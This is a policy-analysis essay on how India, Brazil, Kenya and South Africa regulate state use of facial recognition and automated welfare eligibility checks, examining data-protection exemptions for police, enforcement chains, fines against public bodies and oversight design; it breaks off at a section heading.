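# Can democracies with weak enforcement capacity constrain their own state's AI use?

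## The four countries, their laws and the systems in use

Police forces and ministries in India, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa use artificial intelligence on the public. Cameras compare faces in a crowd with police photographs. Identity systems match a fingerprint or a face before someone can collect food or a pension, and welfare departments run software across linked databases to find claimants who appear to own too much to qualify. All four countries are democracies with a constitutional right to privacy and a data-protection law, but in each, some of the bodies that should enforce those rules against the state lack staff, money or independence, and the courts are often slow. The question is whether a rule can still bind a public body (a ministry, police force, municipality or other arm of the state) under those conditions.

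### Enforcement capacity

Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, skill, legal powers and independence that a body has to make others obey a rule. It differs from the general strength of a state. India's national biometric identity system, Aadhaar, had about 1.34 billion live holders in March 2026 and had completed more than 170 billion identity checks, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). More than 3,100 benefit-payment schemes and 360 public services use it, according to the Bureau's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026). The Data Protection Board is the regulator that applies India's personal-data law. The government invited applications for its chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had appointed none of them by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times'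 *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

An institution can meet some parts of the definition and not others. A regulator may have the power to fine but no inspectors, or good inspectors but a head whom a minister can replace. A court usually has power and independence, but little technical skill and a long queue of cases. A regulator acting against a company can get help from the police to enter premises, from prosecutors, and from the treasury to collect the fine. If it acts against a police force or a ministry, much of that help would have to come from the side it is acting against.

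### How facial recognition works

In the first step, enrolment, an operator loads photographs of people whose identity is known, such as arrest photographs or identity-card portraits, and the software turns each face into a string of numbers. Panoptic's *Facial Recognition Systems in India*, a tracker by the New Delhi digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, describes this string as a digital signature of the face. The software then converts a new image in the same way and computes a score for how closely it resembles each stored one.

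A one-to-one comparison checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a pensioner proves their identity at a counter. A one-to-many comparison searches a whole database for anyone who resembles a given face, and police use this method on crowds. JURIST's 2022 commentary *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition Technology* counted almost twenty Indian states whose police had some form of facial recognition.

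The similarity threshold is the score above which the software reports two faces as a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer of the people the police want. Delhi Police set theirs at 80 per cent, according to records described in The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*. That figure is a score on the software's own scale, not an 80 per cent chance that the match is right. Deccan Herald's *80% accuracy in facial recognition database is a positive match* reported that the police treat lower scores as false positives but still check them against other evidence, so a weak resemblance can remain a lead.

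When a system compares many faces with many records, even a low error rate produces many false matches. Suppose a camera network sees 100,000 faces in a day, compares each with a list of 10,000 suspects, and makes one false match in every million comparisons. It would make a billion comparisons and about 1,000 false matches that day. If 50 people on the list pass the cameras and the system spots 45 of them, officers receive about 1,045 alerts, of which about 4 per cent are correct. The same software would rarely make a false match at a pension counter, where it compares each person with a single record.

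A protest at Jantar Mantar in Delhi in July 2026 gave a rare view of a facial recognition system's results in actual use. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* reported that Delhi Police told the Supreme Court their system had matched 2,873 people there with existing records between 20 and 26 July. Of these, 2,402 were in a database named Crime Kundli and 471 were in police dossiers. The police denied indiscriminate surveillance and said officers would confirm a person's presence before acting on a match. The OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026) records that at least 25 of the people flagged were in jail at the time. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a page on an exam-preparation site, says the check covered 205 people, which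 makes the error rate among them at least 12 per cent. The true rate could be higher because prison records would not reveal that the system had wrongly matched someone who was at home. Whether the rate holds for all 2,873 depends on how the checkers picked the 205.

Error rates also vary by race. A report by federal public defenders and university researchers in Brazil, which Rodrigues (2025) summarised for the state news agency, cites international studies in which some systems erred ten to 100 times more often on Black, Indigenous and Asian faces than on white ones. Better software would only partly fix the unequal effects. In an earlier study of Delhi, the JURIST commentators found that police use of the technology there would disproportionately affect Muslims, because Muslim neighbourhoods are over-represented among the more heavily policed ones.

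### How an automated eligibility check works

The southern Indian state of Telangana has used a system called Samagra Vedika since 2016. Officials first link databases that different departments built for different purposes. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* lists electricity and water connections, house and land ownership, and old-age pension records. The software must then work out which entries concern the same person. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) calls this entity resolution, in which machine-learning algorithms merge the records. The accompanying technical explainer (Amnesty International, 2024) names the supplier as Posidex Technologies, a private company.

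Once the records are joined, the system applies a rule or a score to them. For example, a household that owns a car may not qualify for subsidised food. The Supreme Court noted 17 such parameters when it examined Telangana's ration card cancellations in April 2022, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. An official then sees the system's result and decides whether to cancel the benefit.

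Most of the trouble comes from matching records to the right person. An investigation by The Reporters' Collective, published by the Pulitzer Center, found that the system had confused a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The authorities accepted the software's answer. Officials could overrule it only if they supplied reasons and evidence, while accepting it took no work.

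Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika came into use in 2016, so it cannot account for all the cancellations. A state official told South First that press coverage had found only one genuine applicant whom the system shut out, and that staff make personal checks when it overlooks someone. One documented case does not show whether the error rate is high or low, and a wrongful exclusion is unlikely to be documented if the household never receives notice.

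The two technologies differ in practice. A person whom police stop because of a false match knows at once that something has gone wrong, but a family that loses its ration card may know only that the shop has turned them away.

### The four countries

The four countries suit a comparison because their formal commitments are similar. Each holds competitive elections, has courts that rule against the government, and gives its citizens a right to privacy. They differ in which oversight bodies are strong. India's Supreme Court has wide powers, and much of what outsiders know about police systems comes from disclosures under the country's right-to-information law. Brazil has audit courts that can suspend a public tender, and public defenders who investigate the state. Kenyan judges have halted national programmes at short notice. South Africa has a regulator that is independent by statute and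 a long tradition of litigation over welfare.

**India.** The constitution does not mention privacy, but the Supreme Court held in 2017 that the right to life and personal liberty includes it. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, which lets the government exempt its own agencies. Nagar's *Data Protection Board to have a chairperson and four members* (2025) reports that the rules under the Act came only in November 2025. Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) describes a phased start, with the Board and the definitions first and registration of the intermediaries who manage users' consent a year later. The main duties on those who hold data do not start until 2027. Besides Aadhaar, Panoptic counts 170 government facial-recognition systems with a total outlay of about 15.1 billion rupees, but this includes planned systems. Biometric Update's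 *India has 170 facial recognition systems, but only a handful are operational*, which uses the same tracker, reports that only 20 were running and more than 85 per cent were still between tender and installation. Telangana is well past installation. It had more than 600,000 cameras in 2022, and police there could photograph a person in the street and search for the face from a phone, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*.

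**Brazil.** The 1988 constitution protects private life, and a 2022 amendment added a separate right to the protection of personal data. The general data-protection law (LGPD), passed in 2018 and in force since 2020, largely excludes public security. Its regulator is the national data-protection authority (ANPD). Rodrigues reports that at least 376 facial-recognition projects were active in April 2025 and could watch nearly 83 million people, about 40 per cent of the population. São Paulo's Smart Sampa camera network is among the most prominent. Public spending came to at least 160 million reais, but four of the 27 state and federal-district governments did not answer the researchers. A separate survey by the researchers' university centre found 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025. In one, police in Aracaju pulled João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, out of a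 football crowd and searched him because the software had mistaken him for a fugitive. He complained on social media, and the outcry led the state government of Sergipe to suspend police use of the technology.

**Kenya.** Article 31 of the 2010 constitution protects privacy, including against the unnecessary collection of information about a person's private affairs. The Data Protection Act followed in November 2019. Earlier that year, the government had already taken fingerprints and photographs from more than 35 million people for a national identity programme, Huduma Namba, whose successor is Maisha Namba. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) applies the Act, but the first commissioner took office only in late 2020. Police in Nairobi and Mombasa also have a network of about 1,800 cameras that the telecoms company Safaricom built for them.

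**South Africa.** Section 14 of the 1996 constitution guarantees privacy. Parliament passed the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) in 2013, but most of it took effect only in July 2020, and public bodies and companies had another year to comply. The Information Regulator enforces it and also handles access to government records. The state's largest automated check is on welfare applicants. Since 2020 the social security agency, SASSA, has paid a monthly grant to roughly eight million unemployed adults after checking each applicant against government databases and, later, bank records. The Department of Home Affairs keeps the national store of fingerprints and facial images.

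### The Puttaswamy test

The 2017 Indian judgment is named after K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge who had challenged Aadhaar. Nine judges agreed that privacy is a fundamental right, and their opinions set conditions for any state interference with it. The interference must be authorised by law, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate, meaning that it advances the aim and goes no further than necessary. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul's opinion added procedural safeguards against abuse. Commentators divide the test differently. The JURIST article lists legality, legitimate aim and proportionality, while Carnegie Endowment (2020) separates out necessity and a rational link to the aim.

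Police use of facial recognition in India has difficulty meeting the requirement that it be authorised by law. When asked for the legal basis of its national facial-recognition system, the home ministry cited a 2009 Cabinet note. Carnegie objected that the note is a record of government procedure, not legislation. Kava and Karunakaran noted in *Delhi Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny* that India still had no dedicated statute on the technology in July 2026. Delhi Police had traced their own purchase to a 2018 High Court direction about missing children, a different purpose from scanning a protest.

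The legality requirement is also the easiest for a weak enforcer to apply, because a judge needs only to ask for the statute. Proportionality is harder to judge, because a court must know how often the system errs and what it achieves, and the police hold those figures. The Bombay High Court held in 2019 that the state cannot simply invoke law and order and must show that its action is proportionate, so the agency must produce the evidence. But a government with a parliamentary majority can meet the legality requirement by passing a broad statute. Aadhaar had a statute by 2016, and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld its use for welfare while striking down its use by private companies.

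South Africa and Kenya wrote a similar test into their constitutions. Section 36 of South Africa's constitution allows a limit on a right only under a law of general application, and only if the limit is reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society. Courts weigh the limit's purpose and extent, and whether less restrictive means exist. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled against the country's interception law under this test because the law's safeguards were inadequate. Article 24 of Kenya's constitution closely follows section 36 but also expressly places the burden of justification on the state.

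Brazil's constitution has no general clause of this kind, but its Supreme Federal Court reaches a similar result through its own doctrine of proportionality. In 2020 the court suspended an executive order that would have made phone companies give subscribers' details to the national statistics agency, partly because the order lacked safeguards.

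## How a rule reaches an agency, and where it gets lost

A judge can apply the constitutional tests only to a case that has reached the court. An agency's AI system keeps running unless a rule covers the agency, someone notices the breach, a regulator or court opens a case and decides it while the decision still matters, and the agency obeys.

### The enforcement chain

Because every step has to succeed, the chance that the rule works is the product of the chances at each step. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the law covers the agency in 60 per cent of cases, someone notices 30 per cent of the breaches, half of those lead to a case, 30 per cent of cases end in time, and agencies obey 70 per cent of the decisions:

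0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.019

The rule then stops about 2 per cent of breaches, although no single step looks hopeless. If every decision came in time, it would still stop only about 6 per cent. If someone also noticed every breach, it would stop 21 per cent.

Now suppose the law requires an outside body to check a system at the tender stage, before the agency signs a contract. The law still covers the agency 60 per cent of the time. The checker sees 80 per cent of the tenders, because public bodies normally have to advertise large purchases. Agencies comply with 90 per cent of the decisions, because a supplier is unlikely to deliver without a contract:

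0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43

The tender check works better mainly because it has fewer steps. Nobody has to be harmed and complain first, and a decision can't come too late as long as the agency doesn't yet have the system. But the check misses equipment that a supplier lends or donates, and new uses of a system the agency already owns. A check of the Delhi Police tender, for instance, would have examined the system's use in finding missing children but not its later use at a protest.

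### When the steps depend on one another

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of multiplication well known in their book *Implementation*. By their calculation, a US federal programme needed so many approvals to reach its goal that the success of any programme looked like a paradox. Alexander (1989) re-examined the model in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that its proof depended on its assumptions (including that the steps are independent), that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case.

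The steps in the enforcement chain are not independent of one another. A newspaper scandal makes a regulator more likely to open a case and a minister more likely to give way. People who expect no answer do not complain. A government that wants to protect a system can weaken several steps together, for instance by exempting the agency and leaving the regulator short of staff.

If each figure is the chance of a step succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplying them gives the exact result, however closely the steps are linked. If the figures are averages over all breaches, the product can be far from the truth. The five-step chain would do best if its successes overlapped as much as possible, so that the cases decided in time were also the ones where somebody noticed the breach and the agency obeyed. It would then succeed 30 per cent of the time, the same rate as its weakest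 steps. The tender check would do worst if its failures never overlapped. It would then fail in 40 plus 20 plus 10 per cent of cases and succeed in the other 30. With these averages, links between steps could at most close the gap between the two designs.

Dependence between the steps also changes the value of a reform. Faster rulings might encourage more complaints and make agencies more willing to obey, so the real gain could exceed the 6 per cent in the example. Repeated attempts at enforcement help less than they seem to if the law doesn't cover the agency. If an agency commits ten breaches and the four later steps turn out independently each time, the chance that enforcement succeeds at least once is about 16 per cent. More breaches could never raise it above 60 per cent, the chance that the law covers the agency, because coverage is the same for every breach.

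### Why a fine deters a public body less

Even an enforcer that completes few cases might change behaviour if agencies feared the penalty enough. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form. In Becker (1968), *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if the benefit they expect from it exceeds what they could get by spending their time and money in another way. The expected benefit is

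EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as money, Y is the gain from the offence (including gains that are not money), and U is the value that the person places on an amount. For someone indifferent to risk, the deterrent is simply p times f.

In the invented chain, the first four steps give a 2.7 per cent chance of a timely decision. South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (acts.co.za, 2013) caps the regulator's administrative fines at 10 million rand. An agency that breaks the rule would therefore face an expected fine of at most 270,000 rand. For the expected fine to reach 10 million rand, the actual fine would have to be about 370 million rand.

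Heavy punishment for the few offenders who are caught is an old response to weak enforcement. Becker described its use in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and attributed its appeal to the cost of catching more offenders, which harsher sentences can seem to avoid. But he also cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the size of the punishment. Those studies concern individual criminals, so they are only a loose guide to how ministries behave. If the same holds for ministries, a weak regulator lacks the more effective deterrent, a high chance that violators will be punished.

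The other half, f, also shrinks when the offender is the state. Becker put the social cost of a fine at about zero, apart from collection costs, because someone else receives what the offender loses. When a national ministry pays a fine to the national treasury, the state is both payer and recipient. South Africa pays these fines into its National Revenue Fund. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, as published on the government's India Code site, sends penalties to the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. The ministry still has less to spend that year unless the treasury makes up the difference. A municipality or a state police force loses more, because its money goes to a different level of government.

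The official who chose the system usually pays nothing. Direct evidence comes from lawsuits against American police. *How Governments Pay* (2019), by the law professor Joanna Schwartz, notes that individual officers almost never contribute to settlements and judgments against them. Her earlier study, *Police Indemnification*, covered 44 of the largest police agencies in the country and 37 smaller ones, and found that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money that plaintiffs recovered. These cases may cost the police department little, too. LPE Project's *Who Should Pay for Police Misconduct* calculated that plaintiffs recovered 45 million dollars from Minneapolis police cases between 2003 and 2019, or 2.81 million a year. The annual figure is 0.14 per cent of the city's 2020 budget, and the money came from a central fund whose shortfalls the city covered.

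Making officials pay damages themselves can leave victims uncompensated. Some American cities have begun to test refusing to cover their officers' damages, and Schwartz told The Marshall Project (2025) that plaintiffs would suffer because an officer may not have the money. Discipline avoids that problem because no victim's compensation depends on it. Polity's *Infringement Notice and R5 Million Administrative Fine Issued* (2023) reported that a South African enforcement notice to the justice department included a demand for discipline.

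Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached a similar view of fines from experience. In an open letter to public bodies, the ICO (2022) argued that large fines do not affect shareholders or directors in the public sector as they do in companies. The money comes out of the budget for services, so the victims of a breach are harmed again. For two years the ICO fined public bodies only in the worst cases and otherwise relied on published reprimands. Commissioner John Edwards's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) reported about 60 reprimands and £1.2 million in fines, compared with the £23.2 million in fines that the old approach could have produced. Public authorities told reviewers that publicity deterred them, mainly because it threatened their reputation.

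That is the regulator's own review of its policy, and it relies partly on the opinions of bodies that the policy spared from fines. Many organisations outside central government also knew little about the reprimands. The British approach has support that a weaker regulator may lack. The ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) lists direct access to senior officials, parliamentary committees and the option of taking a concern to Parliament. Embarrassing an agency works best when its minister has to answer to someone for what the agency does.

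Brazil's data-protection law does not allow fines on public bodies. According to the text on the government portal gov.br, the regulator, the ANPD, can instead warn a public body, publicise the breach, block or delete the data, or suspend or prohibit the processing. The law firm TozziniFreire counted only one fine in the ANPD's early enforcement record, 14,400 reais from a private company, while the Health Ministry received warnings. Suspension hurts an agency in a way that a fine does not, because a treasury cannot refund the lost use of a system. But a warning is not enough for the ANPD to suspend or prohibit a public body's processing. It must first have publicised the breach or blocked or deleted the data in the same case.

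### Police patrols and fire alarms

Becker's p depends on somebody noticing the breach. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer reads an agency's documents, commissions studies, makes field visits and holds hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency and raise complaints, such as access to information and the right to challenge a decision in court. The theory predicts that legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do the monitoring and politicians spend their time only on matters that voters care about (Magazinnik, lecture notes, *Introduction to the American Political Process*).

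Inspecting every project takes far more staff than responding to complaints. Brazil has 376 known facial-recognition projects. Suppose an inspector works 220 days a year and needs 40 days to obtain the documents for one project, test the software and write a report. Inspecting every project once a year would take about 68 inspectors. If the regulator instead responded only to complaints, and one project in 20 prompted a complaint each year that took ten days to handle, it would need less than one full-time inspector. The working times and the complaint rate are invented, but the gap would remain even if they changed substantially.

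Alarms cost less because they rely on victims, journalists and campaign groups to find the problem. They fail when those people cannot see it, as when police software matches a protester's face and nobody tells her. South Africa's Information Regulator (2026) describes a case in which an alarm worked. An employee's details appeared on a public municipal website, where the employee could see the breach, and a complaint eventually led to a High Court order.

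India's data protection act shows how a legislature can make it hard for people to alert a regulator to a breach. The Data Protection Board can inquire into a breach after a complaint, a notice of a data leak, a reference from a government or a court's direction. The complaint must come from the person whose data is at issue, so a campaign group cannot complain in its own name. That person must first exhaust the agency's own grievance procedure. If the Board finds her complaint false or frivolous, it can make her pay costs, and the act also allows a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees. Each condition might be reasonable for a dispute with a shop, but together they are a heavy burden on someone who only suspects that a police camera recorded her.

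The American theory also assumes that the legislators who hear the alarm want to respond. A member of Congress can gain votes by taking up a complaint against an agency. In India and South Africa, where the executive normally depends on a parliamentary majority, members of that majority have less reason to embarrass it. Congress also monitors agencies itself, and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point to research showing that its committees spend considerable resources on doing so.

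### What delay costs

A correct ruling can still come too late to help most of the people a system harms. By default, a system either runs until someone stops it or stays off until someone approves it. Suppose a faulty eligibility check runs by default and wrongly cuts off 200 families a month. If the case takes 30 months, 6,000 families will have lost their benefit by the time the court rules against the agency.

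Holding a system back can also harm families, because some systems are useful. Suppose that a good one would help 200 families a month and approval takes four months. Then 800 families go without help during the wait. Nobody knows whether a system is harmful before examining it, so the comparison has to account for how likely each outcome is. If 30 per cent of systems are harmful, letting them all run harms an average of 1,800 families per system (0.3 × 6,000), while holding them all back deprives an average of 560 of help (0.7 × 800). On these figures, prior approval is the better rule as long as it takes less than about 13 months. If approval took as long as the court case, it would deprive an average of 4,200 families of help and would be a much worse rule than letting the systems run.

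The calculation gives equal weight to a family wrongly cut off and a family not yet helped, though many people would give more weight to the first. It also shows why prior approval works poorly where enforcement capacity is low, since an office with too few staff will either delay useful systems for years or approve everything without review.

Delay also affects how the agency behaves. While its system runs, an agency loses nothing by asking for more time, appealing or sending incomplete documents. If the system must wait for approval, it has a reason to answer quickly, which saves the regulator work. Magazinnik's notes include a related criticism of McCubbins and Schwartz by the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, who argues that agencies respond strategically to the procedures set for them and have the advantage of moving first.

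Deadlines in the law do not always remove that advantage. An Indian agency has 60 days to appeal a decision of the Board, and the appeal tribunal must try to finish within six months, but it can take longer if it records its reasons. In Brazil the time limit applies to the sanction. The ANPD can suspend processing for at most six months, with one extension of the same length. If by then it has not secured a correction and is not ready to prohibit the processing, the system can start again.

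### Five tests for a design

The steps a rule passes through to reach an agency, the weakness of fines, the cost of staff and the way delays add up suggest five questions to ask about any rule meant to bind a public body.

1. **Does it cover the police?** If it does not, the first step in the chain is zero for the main users of facial recognition, and a better regulator changes nothing. The Indian Act lifts most of its duties when an agency processes data to prevent, detect or investigate offences.

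2. **Does it act before launch?** An early check avoids the wait for a victim and takes away the agency's reason to stall. It cannot catch a later change of use, so a design that passes this test may still need an alarm.

3. **Can it work without the agency's cooperation?** A court's legality check can, but a judgment on proportionality needs the agency's own figures. The Board in India may not seize equipment if that would disrupt someone's daily work, and it can call on police officers for help, which is of doubtful use when the police are under inquiry. In South Africa, a body that receives a fine may choose a criminal trial instead, and the regulator must then hand the matter to the police service, even if the police are the body it fined.

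4. **How many skilled staff does it need?** The number matters less than the kind. One lawyer can check whether an agency published a required document, while a test of matching software needs engineers, access and time.

5. **Can the executive switch it off?** An independent court is hard to switch off. A regulator is easier if ministers choose its members or approve its staff, and the Indian government does both. For the Act's first five years, the government may also declare that any provision does not apply to a particular data holder for a set period. It can even disable the regulator by doing nothing, as with the Board's empty seats.

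## Agencies that the data laws do not reach

Police forces are the main users of facial recognition, and all four data-protection laws treat them differently from other public bodies. They do this through exemptions, which take an agency or a purpose out of a law's reach. An exemption by purpose covers one kind of work, such as investigating crime, and leaves a body's other work under the law. An exemption by agency covers everything the agency does, including its payroll. Either kind can be unconditional, or can apply only if the agency or the legislature has first taken steps to protect the people concerned.

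### India's two exemptions

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act has both kinds of exemption. Section 17(1)(c) covers data that anyone processes "in the interest of" preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting an offence or a contravention of any law, so it applies to parking violations as well as murder. In India Code's text, the preceding clauses, on legal claims and on the work of courts and regulators, apply only where the processing is necessary. The policing clause has no such requirement, so a police force need not show that it had to use the data.

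The police still have two duties. They must take reasonable security measures, and they are responsible for what their contractors do with the data. They do not have to check that data is accurate before using it in a decision about someone, tell people about a leak or delete old records. People lose their rights to see and correct the data the police hold.

Section 17(2)(a) goes further by allowing exemptions from the whole Act. The central government can exempt any "instrumentality of the State", a term broad enough to include a state police force or a municipality, in the interests of sovereignty, state security, foreign relations or public order, or to prevent incitement to certain offences connected with these. If an exempt agency passes records to the central government, the Act does not cover the government's use of them either.

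The government must publish the notification in the Official Gazette. The law firm Economic Laws Practice (2026) points out that the Act does not require a notification to set a time limit, specify the processing it covers or include safeguards. The government must lay rules made under the Act before Parliament, which can amend or annul them, but it does not have to lay notifications under section 17. The Data Protection Board, whose members the government appoints, could not hear a complaint against an exempted agency, because the agency would have no duty under the Act to breach. The remaining option is a constitutional petition to the Supreme Court or a High Court, but the firm adds that judges would have nothing to weigh if the notification contained only the agency's name.

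No such exemption is in effect, because section 17 starts on 13 May 2027, together with the main duties. In January 2026 the IT ministry proposed bringing the section 17(2) exemptions into force immediately, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy think tank. That would have let the government exempt agencies more than a year before the duties began. In October, Anandan's *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (2026) still gave May 2027 as the date for the full Act. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026) reports that petitioners have already asked the Supreme Court to strike down both clauses.

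Welfare departments get a milder exemption without any notification, because Section 17(4) frees every public body from the duty to delete data it no longer needs. The rights of access and correction cover only data that a person consented to share, so a family whose records Telangana's Samagra Vedika system merged from other departments' databases may have no right to see them. But welfare departments, unlike the police, must still ensure that the data they use to make a decision about someone is accurate and consistent. That duty would help a widow whose late husband the software had mistaken for a car owner.

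### Brazil's promised law

Article 4 of Brazil's LGPD excludes processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. The exemption depends on the purpose of the processing and applies without any government decision. The article requires a separate law to govern this processing. That law must limit the processing to what is proportionate and strictly necessary in the public interest, and must respect due process and the LGPD's general principles. Congress set no deadline for passing it. A committee of jurists gave the Chamber of Deputies a draft in November 2020 and a deputy introduced a bill in 2022, but neither had become law by June 2025, when the justice ministry issued rules of its own.

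The article leaves the ANPD a small role in this field. It can issue technical opinions and recommendations, and it must ask the responsible bodies for impact assessments (written studies of a system's risks to people). It cannot impose the LGPD's sanctions on processing that the law excludes. Because of the word "exclusively", a city that also used its police cameras to manage traffic would arguably bring that use back under the general law.

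*Portaria MJSP Nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil* (Lannes and Furuya, 2025) sets out the main terms of the ministry's rules, Ordinance 961 of 24 June 2025. The ordinance covers AI in public security and criminal investigation, and applies to bodies ranging from federal police forces to security secretariats. Each use must be lawful, suitable for its aim, necessary and proportionate. Officers must review any results that could harm fundamental rights, and someone must monitor the system while it runs. The ordinance permits real-time biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, in five listed situations. In any other situation, a force doesn't need a new law, but it must justify the use and produce studies showing that it has controlled the risks.

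An ordinance is also easier to undo than a statute, because a minister can replace it by signing another one. Most of the country's camera networks belong to states and cities, whose police and guards answer to governors and mayors, not the minister. Lannes and Furuya conclude that practice does not conform to the ordinance. Their evidence is a 2024 survey of 50 projects by O Panóptico, a Brazilian monitoring project unrelated to India's Panoptic tracker. In 55 per cent of the replies, the public body did not name the supplier of its software. The civil police of Amapá denied using facial recognition, although official websites credited the technology with arrests. The survey came before the ordinance, so it can show only how much the forces would have to change to comply.

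### Kenya's minimum duties

Section 51 of Kenya's Data Protection Act exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest". The regulator or a judge can test whether processing is necessary, whereas India's policing clause gives them no such test. Under the same section, no exemption releases anyone from the principles on lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security. Kenyan police must therefore still collect no more data than they need and keep it accurate, while Indian police are exempt from both duties.

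In 2021 the government weakened the necessity test through regulations that treat processing by a national security organ, in pursuit of its mandate, as processing for national security. Kenya's constitution lists three such organs: the defence forces, the intelligence service and the National Police Service. Parliament had based the exemption on the purpose of the processing, but for the police the regulations come close to exempting the whole agency. Other bodies that want to use the national security exemption must apply to a cabinet secretary for a certificate.

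A litigant could argue that a regulation cannot remove the word "necessary" from an Act of Parliament. The argument over the floor is simpler because the Act itself sets the floor and applies it to the police, whatever the regulations provide.

### South Africa's condition

Section 6 of South Africa's POPIA exempts public bodies when they process personal information to prevent, detect, investigate or prove offences, but only "to the extent that adequate safeguards have been established in legislation". If Parliament has not passed those safeguards into law, POPIA still applies to the police.

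This wording gives legislative delay the opposite effect from the one it has in Brazil. The Brazilian police stay outside the general law whether or not Congress passes the special one, so a government that likes the present position can leave the bill alone. In South Africa, a police force that wants to fall outside POPIA needs Parliament to act first, so inaction by Parliament keeps the protection in place even if the regulator does nothing.

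Since a 2010 amendment, South African law has included safeguards on how the police may store and use the fingerprints and photographs they take from suspects. POPIA's exemption applies only as far as such safeguards do, so it can cover those collections. It would be hard to argue that it also covers live searches of the faces of passers-by, which the legislation was not written to control.

The clause has a gap, though, because a separate part of section 6 excludes processing that involves national security, defence or public safety, and on its face the condition about safeguards does not apply there. A police force could try to describe its cameras as a public-safety measure. The best reply is that almost any police work serves public safety, so this reading would make the condition pointless, and courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The Act also does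 not define "adequate". In a dispute, the Information Regulator or a judge would have to decide what it means, but that is a question about the text of a law, which a lawyer can answer without testing any software.

POPIA also lets the Regulator grant exemptions, by notice in the Gazette, where the public interest substantially outweighs the harm to privacy. In India, the government that runs the agencies makes the comparable decision.

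### Secrecy and speed

Indian ministers defended the exemptions in August 2023. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said in an interview quoted by MediaNama (2023) that nobody expects the police to knock on a terrorist's door and ask for consent. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, asked the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, whether officers about to catch an offender should stop to deal with forms. He made the same point about natural disasters, according to Fortune India (2023).

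Both ministers have a point. A suspect who could demand to see his police file would learn that he was under investigation, and one who received notice of a search could destroy the evidence. But other sections of the Act already cover consent, notice and access in such cases. Section 7 lets public bodies process data without consent to perform any function under law or to respond to a disaster, and section 17(1)(c) removes the notice and access duties for criminal investigations. As MediaNama objected, the ministers were defending those narrower provisions rather than section 17(2), which removes all the Act's other protections as well.

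The South African Act shows that narrower wording can meet the same concerns. A public body does not need consent to process data for a public-law duty. It can skip notifying people where that would prejudice the prevention or investigation of offences, and the police can delay telling people about a leak if the news would impede a criminal investigation. Each exception removes one duty for one reason, and the remaining duties include keeping data secure and accurate and not holding it longer than necessary. These duties would not slow an officer in a chase, since the force mostly meets them when it designs and maintains the system. The security duty even helps to keep investigations secret, because a leaked watch-list warns the people on it.

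Vaishnaw also argued, in an interview with ThePrint (*'Doesn't dilute RTI Act'*, 2023), that the European Union's data law, the GDPR, gives governments 16 exemptions, whereas India's are few and rest on grounds already in the constitution. The number of exemptions is a poor measure of how much protection each one removes. Article 23 of the GDPR requires a legislative measure that specifies the purposes, kinds of data, safeguards and retention periods, as Economic Laws Practice notes, and Anandan adds that European police work under a separate data law with its own safeguards. Grounds taken from the constitution help meet the legitimate-aim part of the Puttaswamy test but do not settle whether the measure is proportionate. Vaishnaw told ThePrint that the Act limits how long data can be kept, but this is not true of public bodies, which PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief* lists as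 exempt from storage limits. A later government reply in Parliament, reported by The Wire, described the section 17(2) power as lifting "certain provisions" of the Act, but it lifts all of them.

The government made a better argument in a different case, when it defended a December 2018 order authorising ten central agencies to monitor computers. It told the Supreme Court that naming the agencies restricted the power and removed vagueness, according to Scroll's *Order allowing agencies to monitor computers is in national interest*. A published list tells people which bodies have the power, and it gives officers more certainty than a condition such as "adequate safeguards", which a court might interpret against them years later. But the government also relied on the requirement that a competent authority approve the monitoring, and Section 17(2)(a) contains no such requirement.

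The case for a blanket exemption from data laws is strongest for intelligence agencies, because even a regulator's inspection could expose a source. It is weak for street cameras, which the police often publicize. Even for intelligence agencies, the need for secrecy does not justify an exemption with no end date.

### One camera network under four laws

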